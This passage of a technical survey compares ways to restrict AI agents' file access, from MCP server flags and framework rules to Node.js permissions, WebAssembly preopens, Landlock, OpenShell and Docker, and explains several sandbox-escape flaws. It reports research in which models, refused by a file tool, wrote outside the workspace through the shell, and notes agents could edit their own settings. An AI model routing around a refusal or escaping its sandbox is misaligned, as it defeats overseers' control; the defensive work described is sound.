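native-mcp's documentation defines the flag as hiding five tools from `tools/list`: `write_file`, `create_directory`, `move_file`, `delete_file` and `delete_directory`. It also labels each of them "disabled" in this mode, but doesn't specify how the server answers a direct call. If the flag only filters the list, any client that sends `write_file` can still change files wherever the account's permissions allow it. Many harnesses would probably reject an unlisted name first, but then the limit is in the harness, not the server.

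The Model Context Protocol treats a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, so a server that never registers its write tools should reject calls to them without extra code. The owner can test this by sending the server a `tools/call` request for `write_file` with a harmless path, then checking whether the file was written.

failuresmith's *PM_003 — Read-only intent not enforced in MCP server*, a post-mortem on a small personal site, describes a filesystem server that failed this test more openly. It expressed its read-only promise only through `readOnlyHint`, listed its writing tools anyway and carried out calls to them. The proposed fix both removes the tools from the list and makes the server reject calls to them, with tests for each. Doing both is sensible. The refusal enforces the limit, while the shorter list saves the model from wasting calls on tools it can't use.

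The flag also applies to all of the server's directories. To read in one directory and write in another, the user has to run two copies of the server, and the copy without the flag can both read and write.

### Rules by path and operation

Deep Agents, an agent framework from LangChain, keeps the tools visible and refuses particular calls. Each rule, called a `FilesystemPermission`, names operations, paths and a mode. LangChain's *Permissions* gives this rule for a read-only agent:

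```python
FilesystemPermission(
    operations=["write"],
    paths=["/**"],
    mode="deny",
)
```

"Write" covers `write_file`, `edit_file` and, in newer versions, `delete`. The rule applies to any call the model makes to these tools, even if the model isn't supposed to know the tool exists. Reads are unrestricted because the framework allows any call that no rule matches.

When rules conflict, the first match wins. The project from the previous example, moved to `/workspace`, would need four rules in this order:

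1. Deny reading and writing `/workspace/.env`.
2. Deny writing `/workspace/config.toml`.
3. Allow reading and writing `/workspace/**`.
4. Deny reading and writing `/**`.

If the third rule is at the top, it matches `.env` and `config.toml` before the two narrower rules do, so the agent can read the keys and change the configuration. The narrower rules are still in the file, so the mistake is easy to miss in a review. Without the fourth rule, the agent can use every other path the backend offers.

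Pydantic's lists avoid the ordering mistake. Claude Code also avoids it because its deny rules take precedence over rules that ask the user or allow a call, according to its documentation. But neither can make an exception to a denial. Deep Agents can, if a rule that allows `/workspace/secrets/README.md` comes before one that denies the rest of `secrets`. Giving denials precedence seems the better default for a jail, since a misplaced rule then blocks a file instead of exposing it.

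Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent can start, can also lose rules. A subagent inherits its parent's rules unless it has its own list, which replaces the parent's entirely. For example, a programmer who wants a read-only reviewer might give it a single rule that denies all writing. The reviewer couldn't change anything, but it could read outside `/workspace`, which its parent can't.

Some tool calls affect more files than the path they specify. Deleting a directory requires write permission for everything inside it, and LangChain's tool refuses the whole deletion if a rule denies any one file. In the JavaScript version, when the files are on a real disk, a rule that denies either a symlink or its target blocks the call, according to LangChain's *FilesystemMiddlewareOptions*. The allow rules must also cover the target, which Pydantic's allowed patterns don't have to do.

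Neither framework's rules apply to shell commands, but LangChain handles this better. LangChain's JavaScript version stops with a configuration error if a programmer combines path rules with a backend that can run commands, unless they disable the `execute` tool or limit the rules to separate storage. Pydantic permits the combination and documents that the rules don't cover shell commands. LangChain's rules also don't cover custom tools or MCP servers, so an agent that has the reference filesystem server can use it to read files the rules deny.

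Each Deep Agents rule specifies its operation, so Deep Agents can also deny reading and allow writing for the same path, which Pydantic's patterns can't do. In the JavaScript version of Deep Agents, blocking reads this way requires a rule, because `read_file` can't be left out of a custom list of visible tools.

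## File access that must be granted, in Node.js and WebAssembly

The path rules in Pydantic AI and Deep Agents don't cover other code in the same process, but a language runtime, the program that executes the code, can limit file access for all of it. Node.js, which runs the reference MCP filesystem server, has an optional mode that starts programs with almost no file access, and WebAssembly programs start with none. Node.js grants access by comparing path strings, while WebAssembly's system interface uses directory handles.

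### Separate flags for reading and writing

In Node.js, the flag `--permission` turns the mode on. According to Node's documentation, the process then needs a further flag for each kind of access, including files, the network, child processes and native add-ons. This command starts a file server that can read in one directory and write in another:

```
node --permission \
  --allow-fs-read=/opt/file-server \
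  --allow-fs-read=/srv/job/in \
  --allow-fs-write=/srv/job/out \
  /opt/file-server/server.js
```

The first grant lets the server load its own code. If a tool tries to read `/srv/job/out/report.txt`, Node.js throws an `ERR_ACCESS_DENIED` error that includes the missing permission and the path. The grant for `out` is therefore write-only. Neither the reference server's settings nor Pydantic's patterns can express a write-only grant. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, has a similar pair of flags, `--allow-read` and `--allow-write`.

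Existing tools may not work under a write-only grant, because many of them read before they write. For example, the reference server's `write_file` first calls `realpath` on its target. That call probably requires read permission, so `write_file` would fail. A server that runs with write-only access has to avoid calls that need read permission.

A program can also give up rights while it runs. For example, it might read a configuration file at startup and then call `process.permission.drop('fs.read', '/etc/myapp')`. It can't undo the drop, and files that are already open stay open. A program can drop only the exact path that was granted, so if it was granted a whole directory, it can't drop a single file inside.

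Node.js ignores everything after an asterisk in these flags, so `/srv/job/*.csv` grants every file in `/srv/job`, and `/srv/job*` also covers `/srv/job-old`. If a granted directory exists at startup, Node.js adds `/*` to its path. If it doesn't exist yet, the grant covers only that exact path, and later writes inside the directory fail.

The same flags can restrict the reference server, since `npx` passes them on through its `--node-options` argument. They would have stopped the prefix flaw, because `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` doesn't match `/private/tmp/allow_dir/*`, but not the symlink flaw if the link was inside the allowed directory.

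### What the permission model leaves open

Node.js follows symlinks even when they lead outside the granted paths. The documentation lists this as a known limitation and leaves users responsible for keeping relative symlinks out of granted paths. This is hard to guarantee when an agent clones repositories. Go's `os.Root` and the Linux flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH` block symlinks that lead outside the permitted directory.

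Other routes around the flags don't need a link:

- Operations on a file that is already open mostly bypass the check.
- The built-in SQLite module may reach files that the flags don't grant.
- Options such as `--env-file` read their files before the permission model starts.
- A restricted process can make another Node.js process under the same user account open its debugger.

The Node.js documentation calls the permission model a "seat belt" for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass it. It is therefore a reasonable second check for a file server whose tools accept only paths from the language model. The server's code is trusted, though it may contain mistakes, and an injected prompt can change only the arguments. If the agent can run its own JavaScript in the process, the permission flags no longer provide a boundary.

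The model also has an audit mode, `--permission-audit`, which reports violations but lets the operations continue. Developers can use it to find out which grants a server needs, but a server left in this mode has no protection.

### Links that a restricted program could create

On 13 January 2026, Node.js released fixes for eight flaws, three of them in the permission model. Schaumann (2026) notes in *NodeJS Security Releases (CVE-2025-55131, CVE-2025-55130, CVE-2025-59465, and others)* that the project had planned the release for 15 December, which is why the notice's URL contains "december-2025".

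The most serious of the three flaws let a program bypass both file flags. According to Node.js' *Tuesday, January 13, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), a script with access only to its current directory could combine directories and relative symlinks to read and write files elsewhere. Tenable's *CVE 2025 55130* describes the flaw the same way. It affected all four supported release lines, from 20 to 25.

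A short example shows how such a chain can defeat a text comparison. Suppose a script may read and write only in `/srv/job`:

1. It creates a directory `x` and, inside it, a symlink `y` whose target is `..`. The link leads to `/srv/job`, which is still inside the grant.
2. It asks for `x/y/../keys/token`. As text, this shortens to `x/keys/token`, which is also inside the grant.
3. The kernel follows `y` to `/srv/job`, goes up to `/srv`, and opens `/srv/keys/token`.

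None of these links points outside on its own. The published description of the real attack doesn't include its exact steps, but the attack involved the same elements.

With the fix, a program needs full read and write permission to create a symlink. This stops a restricted program from building the chain itself, but also from creating harmless links. The documentation for the current version, 26, still warns about existing links.

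Another of the three flaws, CVE-2026-21636, concerned Unix domain sockets, which local programs use to talk to each other and which usually appear as names in the filesystem. In Node.js 25, a program without network permission could connect to any local socket. On a machine that runs Docker, a program can often control the containers through a socket, and may be able to use it to mount the host's files. A plugin that can connect to such services may therefore reach files that its grants don't cover.

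### Is changing a timestamp a write?

The last of the three, CVE-2025-55132, let a program with only read permission change a file's access and modification times. The Node.js function `utimes` sets these times by path and checks for write permission, but `futimes`, which sets them on an open file, had no such check. A program could therefore open a file for reading and then change its timestamps.

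Node.js rated the flaw low in severity and gave one consequence, that someone could hide activity and make logs less reliable. But the build tool `make` also compares timestamps to decide what to rebuild, and some backup programs skip a file whose size and modification time haven't changed. An agent with "read-only" access could therefore cause a build to use stale code without changing the source's contents.

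It makes sense to count a metadata change as a write only when the caller chooses to make it. Many systems automatically update a file's access time when a program reads it, so a rule that counted every metadata change as a write would forbid reading. Under the narrower rule, a call that sets a timestamp on `in/data.csv` has the effect (`/srv/job/in/data.csv`, write), and so does a call that changes the file's owner or permissions.

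Node.js fixed the flaw by disabling `futimes` whenever the permission model is on, even for programs with write permission. According to the documentation, Node.js can't match an operation on an open file to a path grant. For the same reason, it also disables `fchmod` and `fchown`, which change permissions and owners. This is safe but crude, because a program that unpacks an archive and restores the files' timestamps has to use the path-based function instead. A runtime that stored the permission with the open file could allow these operations when the grant permits them.

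### Directories that the host hands in

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, which a host program runs in isolation. A WebAssembly program, called the guest, can't call the operating system directly and can use only the functions that the host provides. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of these functions for files, clocks, the network and other services.

WASI has no call that opens a file by an absolute path on the host. Every file operation starts from a handle the guest already holds, and the host supplies the first handles as preopened directories, or preopens. Wasmtime is a widely used WASI host, and Wasmtime's *WasiCtxBuilder* documents how another program, such as a harness, sets them up:

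```rust
let mut wasi = WasiCtxBuilder::new();
wasi.preopened_dir("/srv/job/in", "in", FsPerms::ReadOnly)?;
wasi.preopened_dir("/srv/job/out", "out", FsPerms::ReadWrite)?;
```

The guest can access two directories under the names `in` and `out`. To read `in/data.csv`, it passes the handle for `in` and the relative path `data.csv`. It has no handle for a directory containing `/srv/keys/token`, and Wasmtime prevents it from using `..` to go above a preopened directory. Without these lines, the guest could not access any files. By default, it also receives no environment variables.

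Wasmtime's *filesystem.rs*, the source file behind this interface, shows how the host applies the permissions when a guest opens a file:

1. It works out from the flags whether the call would write. Creating or emptying a file counts as writing.
2. If the call would write and the preopen is read-only, it refuses before contacting the operating system.
3. It opens the path relative to the directory handle, using a library that keeps the lookup inside that directory.
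4. It attaches the preopen's permission to the new handle, so files and subdirectories inherit it.

The permission stays with the handle, so Wasmtime can check it again when the guest changes an open file's length or timestamps. Wasmtime treats setting a timestamp as a write but requires no separate permission to read a file's size or times.

Wasmtime's `FsPerms` has only two values, `ReadOnly` and `ReadWrite`, so a host can't create a write-only preopen. Wasmtime 45.0.2 still had separate read and write bits for files, and another set of permissions for directories. The table compares the current interface with Node.js when each grants read access to `in` and the narrowest write access it can to `out`.

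| Operation | Node.js | Wasmtime |
|---|---|---|
| Read `in/data.csv` | allows | allows |
| Create `out/report.txt` | allows | allows |
| Read `out/report.txt` back | refuses | allows |
| Read a file in `in` through a symlink to `/srv/keys` | allows | refuses |
| Set a timestamp on `in/data.csv` | refuses | refuses |

Node.js can grant write access without read access, but it doesn't stop links from leading outside the granted directory. Wasmtime does stop them, but it can't grant write access alone. A plugin author who wants both protections can compile the writing tool to WebAssembly, give it a read-write preopen for `out`, and offer the model no function that returns file contents. Preventing reads then depends on the tool's code, though a mistake there exposes only the files in `out`. Even a write-only grant can leak information through errors, such as one that reveals that a name already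 exists.

### Read-only files that a guest could change

Wasmtime's older permissions had two flaws in 2026 that let a guest modify files marked read-only. Both arose when a host let the guest change a directory, such as by creating and deleting entries, but only read the files in it.

A guest could empty a file by opening it with only the "truncate" flag, which cuts a file to zero length. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) reproduces the code and its one-line fix:

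```rust
if oflags.contains(OpenFlags::TRUNCATE) {
    opts.truncate(true).write(true);
    open_mode |= OpenMode::WRITE;   // the missing line
}
```

The second line made the operating system open the file for writing. Wasmtime's check used `open_mode`, which still recorded only read access, so the check passed. The host needed a correct list of operations that count as writes, but its list omitted one that destroys the whole file. Wasmtime's command-line program wasn't affected because it always allowed writing to files.

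The other flaw involved hard links. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes how a guest could link a read-only file into a second, writable preopen and then overwrite it there. For example, the guest could give the read-only file `in/config.toml` a second name, `out/config.toml`, and write to it through that name. Renaming had the same flaw, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-58494 Detail*, which lists 24.0.11, 36.0.12, 45.0.3 and 46.0.1 as the first fixed versions.

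Neither attack reached outside the preopened directories. The second worked because the permission was attached to the directory the guest used to reach the file, not to the file itself. Separate grants for `in` and `out` therefore protect a file only if nothing can move or link it from one to the other. Wasmtime now refuses to link or rename a file between preopens unless both are writable. A hard link that already exists in `out` still bypasses the separate grants, much as `copy.txt` does with a root handle.

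The current `FsPerms` values no longer allow the mixed settings that both flaws required. Host programs lose some flexibility, including the old write bit, but have fewer combinations to get wrong.

### Escapes from a preopen

Handles keep a guest inside its directories only if the host resolves every path correctly. In 2024, a flaw in Wasmer, another WebAssembly host, let guests escape through symlinks. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmer package*, Wasmer followed a symlink out of a preopen when the guest tried to open the file with both create and write access. The reference MCP server had a similar flaw in its code for handling new files.

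Wasmtime also had a sandbox escape in 2026. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4 as fixed versions. Go's July flaw in `os.Root` also depended on a trailing slash, so a test suite for any jail should include paths such as `latest/` and symlinks whose targets end in a slash.

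Node's documentation describes following an existing link out of the granted paths as a limitation, while Wasmer's advisory treats similar behaviour as a vulnerability. WASI hosts run code that may be hostile, so a guest that follows a link to the host's files defeats the host's main protection. The assumption that code may be hostile is also more suitable for an agent that writes and runs its own programs, but these flaws are a reason to keep the host up to date and to run it under an account with few rights.

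A host can also avoid giving the guest any real directory. Rivet's *Filesystem*, a page about the agent product agentOS, describes preopens that lead to a virtual filesystem in a separate, trusted process. That process can store files in memory or forward requests to a host directory or a cloud store. Host and remote mounts are read-only by default. When files are stored in memory, a symlink cannot lead to anything on the host's disk.

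According to the page, there is also no check-to-use race, because the trusted process resolves and confines each path during the operation. This is plausible for changes the guest makes. But when a host directory is behind the mount, other programs on the host can change it, and the claim would hold only if the process also opened files relative to handles. Rivet notes that language models wrote most of these architecture pages and people then reviewed them, so the source code would be better evidence.

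### A path that is itself the permission

In Node.js and WASI, an operation outside the grant fails when the program runs. A typed language can reject some of these programs before they start. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes a Haskell program instead of calling tools one at a time. The paper's system, ELBA, runs the program only if it has the expected type. Otherwise, the model receives the error and tries again.

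In Haskell, a function's type shows whether it can have effects such as reading a file. Ordinary file functions have the type `IO`. For file access within a directory, Zhou and colleagues define a narrower type, `RIO`, with these operations:

```haskell
evalRIO  :: String -> RIO a -> IO a
(//)     :: Path -> String -> Path
readRIO  :: Path -> RIO String
writeRIO :: Path -> String -> RIO ()
ls       :: Path -> RIO [Path]
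```

A `Path` is a capability. The module that defines it hides its constructor, so a program can't make one from a string. The developer calls `evalRIO` with the root directory, which produces the first `Path`, and the operator `//` narrows it to something further down the tree. The model's program might look like this:

```haskell
copyData :: Path -> RIO ()
copyData root = do
  contents <- readRIO (root // "in/data.csv")
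  writeRIO (root // "out/copy.csv") contents
```

The model can't call `evalRIO` to grant itself access to another directory, because the result has the type `IO` and the program must have the type `RIO`. A few Haskell functions bypass this distinction, but a restricted version of the language called Safe Haskell excludes them.

The type checker catches only some of the escapes from the `/srv/job` tree. With `root` standing for `/srv/job`, the results are:

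| Expression | What stops it |
|---|---|
| `readFile "/srv/keys/token"` | the type checker, because `readFile` has type `IO` |
| `readRIO "/srv/keys/token"` | the type checker, because a string isn't a `Path` |
| `readRIO (root // "../keys/token")` | `//`, when the program runs |
| `readRIO (root // "latest/token")` | `//`, when the program runs and follows the link |
| `readRIO (root // "copy.txt")` | nothing, because the hard link is inside the root |

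The third and fourth expressions have valid types. A string's type doesn't show whether it contains `..`, and a symlink's target can change after compilation. `//` therefore has to resolve the path and check that the result is still inside the directory, as `validatePath` does in the reference server.

The types prevent a program from skipping the check the way the files-stdio server's search did. In ELBA, a search function that passed an unchecked string to `readRIO` wouldn't compile. The programmer has to get `//` and `ls` right, and the type checker makes every later use go through them. `ls` needs separate care because it returns a `Path` for each directory entry, including symlinks.

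The check-to-use race can also remain, because `//` checks the path when it creates the value, but `readRIO` may use that value much later. If `Path` stores a string, the race exists unless `readRIO` opens the file with `openat2`. Storing an open handle instead also prevents it. The published interface would allow any of these designs, since the constructor is hidden and the model's programs would look the same.

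### Narrowing a grant for a subagent

If a capability is an ordinary value, one part of a program can pass it to another. For example, a main agent can ask a subagent for a function of type `Path -> RIO ()` and call it with `root // "in"`. The subagent's code then works in the `in` directory and has no `Path` for anything above it. In Deep Agents, by contrast, a subagent's own rules replace its parent's, so they can allow more access than the parent's rules do.

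Zhou and colleagues also compare their approach with permission rules for shell commands. In March 2026, a bug made Claude Code check only the first part of a command joined with `&&` against its deny list. Even a correct check can miss `python -c "open('denied.txt').read()"`, because it examines the shell command but not what the Python code does. ELBA avoids both problems by giving the model a language in which every file operation has a type, but the model then can't use a shell. Many coding tasks depend on compilers, test runners and other programs that would need an operating-system sandbox.

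The paper proves that any property the language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls, as long as ELBA checks the generated code first. The proof covers the rule that `readRIO` needs a `Path`, but not whether `//` resolves symlinks correctly.

The paper reports no attack tests for the filesystem version. Its experiments cover bibliographies and simulated Slack tasks, so they mainly show that models can work in this style. The Slack runs averaged 0.13 retries for type errors, and 7 of 2,688 runs ended after too many failures. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 10 of 21 ordinary tasks with the stricter information-flow rules on, and 18 with them off. That drop comes from the rules about mixing trusted and untrusted data, and a directory limit alone would probably reduce completions much less.

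A `Path` in this interface permits both reading and writing, so possession of `root // "out"` is enough to read a report back. A small change to the types would separate the rights:

```haskell
readRIO  :: Path Read  -> RIO String
writeRIO :: Path Write -> String -> RIO ()
```

Here `Read` and `Write` are labels that exist only for the type checker, and `//` would keep the label when it narrows a path. The developer could give the model a `Path Read` for `in` and a `Path Write` for `out`. A program that tried to read from `out` would then fail to compile, as long as no function converts one kind of path into the other.

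## Limits set outside the tool by Landlock, OpenShell and Docker

A containment check applies only to the calls that pass through it. If a file tool blocks access to `/srv/keys/token`, a shell tool in the same harness may still open it, because the shell calls the operating system directly, without running the file tool's code. A library that a script loads, or a second MCP server running as its own process, may bypass the check in the same way.

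*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tool that validates patches, as advertised, but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The agent's transcript shows an ordinary call with an ordinary result, and no other tool's path check runs.

A sandbox avoids this problem because the kernel handles every attempt to open a file, whichever tool or library makes it, and can apply one rule to all of them.

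### What coding agents enforce by default

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in recent versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in a container and tried to write a file outside the agent's workspace. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so those results depended only on the harness.

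In its default mode, Codex CLI relies on a kernel sandbox to stop writes outside the workspace, while Claude Code relies on an approval prompt. Gemini CLI's file tool itself checks the path and rejects such writes, including when the path uses `..` or a symlink. It does this even in bypass mode, where the user has turned off the usual approvals. In that mode, the file tools in Codex CLI and Claude Code write outside the workspace, as does the shell in all three agents.

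In all five Gemini CLI runs with a real model in control, the model eventually wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can respond to a refusal by trying another tool. The path tests covered only writing, so they don't show what these agents can read outside the workspace.

In bypass mode, each agent could also write to its own settings file, and Gemini CLI could do so in its edits mode too. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the agents then adopted the new settings. In all 45 runs, a subagent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

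### How Landlock works

Landlock is a part of the Linux kernel that lets a process give up some of its own file access. It arrived in Linux 5.13 and doesn't require administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation for it, describes three steps:

1. The process creates a ruleset that lists the rights it wants to control. It will lose each listed right everywhere except where a rule grants it. With one exception, it keeps any right it leaves off the list.
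2. It adds rules. Each rule contains a handle to a directory and the rights that apply to everything beneath it.
3. It applies the ruleset to itself.

There are 17 file rights. These matter most for a file tool, with the prefix `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_` left out:

| Right | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `READ_FILE` | opening a file for reading |
| `READ_DIR` | opening a directory or listing it |
| `WRITE_FILE` | opening a file for writing |
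| `TRUNCATE` | changing a file's length, including cutting it to zero |
| `MAKE_REG`, `MAKE_DIR`, `MAKE_SYM` | creating a file, directory or symlink |
| `REMOVE_FILE`, `REMOVE_DIR` | deleting or renaming a file or an empty directory |
| `REFER` | moving or hard-linking a file into another directory |

`REFER` is the exception in the first step. Landlock denies it by default, even if the ruleset doesn't list it.

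When the process opens a file, the kernel resolves the path and then looks for a rule on the directories that contain the resulting file. This prevents both symlink escapes and the race between checking a path and using it.

A process can't remove its Landlock ruleset. Each further ruleset it applies adds a layer, up to 16 in total, and an access succeeds only if every layer and the account's ordinary permissions allow it. Child processes inherit all the layers, so a program that the server starts has the same limits.

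By default, a Landlock ruleset covers only the thread that applies it and any threads or processes that thread later starts. A server that already runs several threads could therefore leave some of them unrestricted. Version 8 of Landlock's interface added a flag that applies the ruleset to every thread in the process. On older kernels, a small launcher can apply the ruleset before starting the server.

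### Reading from `in` and writing to `out`

This code gives a process read-only access to `/srv/job/in` and write-only access to `/srv/job/out`. It leaves out error checks:

```c
#define FS(right) LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_##right

struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs =
        FS(EXECUTE)  | FS(READ_FILE)   | FS(READ_DIR)   |
        FS(WRITE_FILE) | FS(TRUNCATE)  | FS(REFER)      |
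        FS(MAKE_REG) | FS(MAKE_DIR)    | FS(MAKE_SYM)   |
        FS(MAKE_SOCK) | FS(MAKE_FIFO)  | FS(MAKE_CHAR)  |
        FS(MAKE_BLOCK) | FS(REMOVE_FILE) | FS(REMOVE_DIR) |
        FS(IOCTL_DEV) | FS(RESOLVE_UNIX),
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr in = {
    .allowed_access = FS(READ_FILE) | FS(READ_DIR),
    .parent_fd = open("/srv/job/in", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
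};
landlock_add_rule(rules, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &in, 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr out = {
    .allowed_access = FS(WRITE_FILE) | FS(TRUNCATE) | FS(MAKE_REG),
    .parent_fd = open("/srv/job/out", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
};
landlock_add_rule(rules, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &out, 0);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
```

The `prctl` line stops the process from gaining privileges by starting a program that runs as another user. Landlock requires this line for ordinary accounts. A launcher would need a third rule allowing it to read and execute the server's program and libraries.

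These are the results under the two rules:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `in/data.csv` | works |
| Write to `in/data.csv` or delete it | fails |
| Read `/srv/keys/token`, directly or through a symlink in `in` | fails |
| Create `out/report.txt`, or overwrite it in place | works |
| Read `out/report.txt` back, or list `out` | fails |
| Open `out/report.txt` for reading and writing together | fails |
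| Rename or delete a file in `out` | fails |
| Look up the size of `/srv/keys/token` | works |
| Change the timestamps of `in/data.csv` | works |

The last two assume that the account's ordinary permissions allow them.

Tools that read a file before writing to it will fail, as they do under a write-only grant in Node.js. A library that opens a file in a mode that permits reading will also fail, even if it never reads. The reference MCP server overwrites a file by writing a temporary file and then renaming it, which requires `REMOVE_FILE` on `out`. That right also permits deletion, but this adds little risk because the process can already empty any file there.

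`TRUNCATE` is separate from `WRITE_FILE` because a program can open a file for reading and empty it in the same call, without needing the right to write, which is similar to the Wasmtime flaw. Landlock couldn't block this before version 3 of its interface, so on an older kernel the process could empty `in/data.csv` despite the read-only rule. Salaün recommends granting `TRUNCATE` and `WRITE_FILE` together or not at all, since some filesystems also let a program shorten a file with `WRITE_FILE` alone.

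Wasmtime's other flaw let a guest link a read-only file into a writable directory. Landlock forbids a move or link that would give the file more rights than it had. Linking a file from `in` to `out` would make it writable, and linking one the other way would make it readable, so Landlock would block both even if the rules granted `REFER` on both directories.

### What Landlock doesn't restrict

Landlock cannot restrict `stat`, which looks up metadata, or the calls that change permissions, owners and timestamps. The rule for `in` therefore makes file contents read-only, but not metadata. The process can also check whether a file exists in any directory its account can search, so a tool like Pydantic's `file_info` still needs its own containment check.

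The restrictions also don't apply to files that were already open, so a server should close anything it no longer needs before it restricts itself. A hard link that already exists in `in` still works, because its directory has a rule that permits reading.

A sandboxed process can also get around the rules by connecting to local services through Unix sockets, as was possible in Node.js. From version 9 of its interface, Landlock can use `RESOLVE_UNIX` to block connections to sockets that have a path in the filesystem and were created by a process outside the sandbox.

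Within one layer, a Landlock rule also can't make an exception to a broader one, because a right applies if any rule for the file or a directory above it grants that right. A read-only rule for `/srv/job/config.toml` has no effect if another rule makes all of `/srv/job` writable. Pydantic's read-only patterns can protect that file in place, but with Landlock, moving the file to a separate directory is simpler.

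### OpenShell's two lists

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents, uses Landlock but replaces its rights with two lists. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, an agent can read paths in `read_only`, read and write paths in `read_write`, and access nothing else. The closest policy to the rule set above would be:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: false
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /srv/job/in]
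  read_write: [/srv/job/out, /tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
```

The agent could read back anything in `out`, because OpenShell has no list for write-only paths. `include_workdir` is off because it would add the agent's working directory to `read_write`. OpenShell rejects a policy that makes all of `/` writable or has `..` in a path.

The last line changes the default, `best_effort`, to `hard_requirement`. Under `best_effort`, OpenShell skips a path it can't open and applies the remaining rules, which is safe because a missing rule only takes access away. But if the kernel doesn't support Landlock, or if OpenShell can open none of the paths, the sandbox starts without Landlock. The agent can then access any file that its user account can, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. OpenShell reports this as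 a high-severity finding, but users who don't read the findings will miss it. `hard_requirement` is the better choice for a jail because it makes OpenShell refuse to start the sandbox instead.

The file policy stays fixed until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, but the network policy can change while the sandbox runs. This prevents an agent from talking a user into widening its file access halfway through a task. It also means that correcting a poorly chosen file policy requires a new sandbox, and Joos and Pradel argue that fixed policies for software tasks are often too loose, too tight or both.

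Users can't grant write-only access in an OpenShell policy file because the format has no list for it, although Landlock itself has separate read and write rights. In a pull request from May 2026, Lezar (2026) made OpenShell grant only `WRITE_FILE` in `/proc`, instead of read-write access, because NVIDIA's CUDA software needs to write a thread's name to a file there.

A writable path can also contain files that control the agent. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product that runs the OpenClaw agent in OpenShell, keeps the agent's gateway configuration in a directory that is writable by default. A preview of its documentation, NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, warns that the agent could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server.

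The page recommends locking the directory for sensitive work, and describes a tool that replaces each protected file with a new copy. Existing hard links and open handles to the old file can't be used to change the new one, a protection that Landlock alone doesn't provide.

### Docker mounts and policies

A container can limit an agent by leaving files out of its view of the disk. OpenClaw uses Docker this way. In OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent*, a research agent has a folder of reference material mounted as `ro` and a folder for drafts mounted as `rw`:

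```json5
binds: [
  "/srv/shared/reference:/reference:ro",
  "/srv/shared/drafts:/drafts:rw",
]
```

The agent can't open a host folder that isn't mounted, and each mount's mode applies to every process in the container. The OpenClaw project prefers mounts to a list of allowed paths in its own code. Such a list would need a check in every part of the program that touches a file, and it still wouldn't cover the shell. As with the reference server in a container, mounts have no write-only mode, so the agent can read its old drafts.

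Docker's own sandbox product for agents has rules for which host directories a developer may mount. An organisation's administrator can allow or deny `read` and `write` as separate actions, but a writable mount needs both a `read` rule and a `write` rule, according to Docker's *Filesystem access policies*. A `write` rule alone doesn't permit any mount, so administrators can't grant write-only access and have the same choices as with OpenShell's lists.

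According to Docker's *Organization policies*, a denial overrides any permission, and a developer's local rules can't widen what the organisation allows. Without an organisation policy, a developer can mount any host path. The rules control which directories can be mounted, but not which files inside them an agent can read or change, according to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*. If `/srv/job` contains a `.env` file, approving the directory approves the file too.

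### The three modes of jai

Stanford's jai is a Linux sandbox that a user starts by typing `jai` before the agent's name. It exists partly because other tools take more effort to use. Bubblewrap, for example, builds a sandbox from Linux namespaces, but the caller has to specify every part of the filesystem that the program will see.

In all three modes, the agent can read and write its working directory, and temporary directories are private to the sandbox. The rest of the disk, apart from the home directory, is read-only. Stanford's *Run the agent. Keep your files* compares the modes:

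| Mode | Home directory | Account | Protection from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | the real files, with changes saved separately | the user's | weak: home files stay readable |
| Strict | empty | a separate `jai` account | strong: the account can't open the user's private files |
| Bare | empty | the user's | weak: private files outside the home directory stay readable |

An unnamed sandbox uses casual mode by default. This mode protects files in the home directory from damage by writing the agent's changes to a separate layer, but it does little to stop a prompt-injected agent from collecting secrets. A named sandbox uses strict mode if the `jai` account exists and bare mode otherwise, so anyone who expects strict mode should check that the account exists.

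One reason to choose bare mode is that strict mode doesn't work with home directories on NFS, a network filesystem. Even strict mode exposes any secret in the working directory, and Stanford's *Security Model* calls jai as a whole "a casual sandbox". No mode can make a directory writable but unreadable.

### Which of them can express write-only access

| System | Read-only | Write-only |
|---|---|---|
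| Landlock | yes | yes |
| OpenShell policy lists | yes | no |
| Docker bind mounts | yes | no |
| Docker organisation rules | yes | no |
| jai | yes, outside the working and home directories | no |

Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox used in the MCP server study, can also grant write-only access because its profiles treat reading and writing files as separate operations. Claude Code's optional sandbox may support this too. A commenter on *Go hard on agents, not on your filesystem* (mazieres, 2026) posted a configuration for it with `allowRead`, `denyRead`, `allowWrite` and `denyWrite` lists. Allowing writes to `out` while denying reads there should make it write-only, but the comment includes no test of that combination.

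The products understandably leave out write-only access. They sandbox the whole agent, including its shell, and a compiler or test runner often has to read files it has just written, so a write-only workspace would break ordinary coding work.

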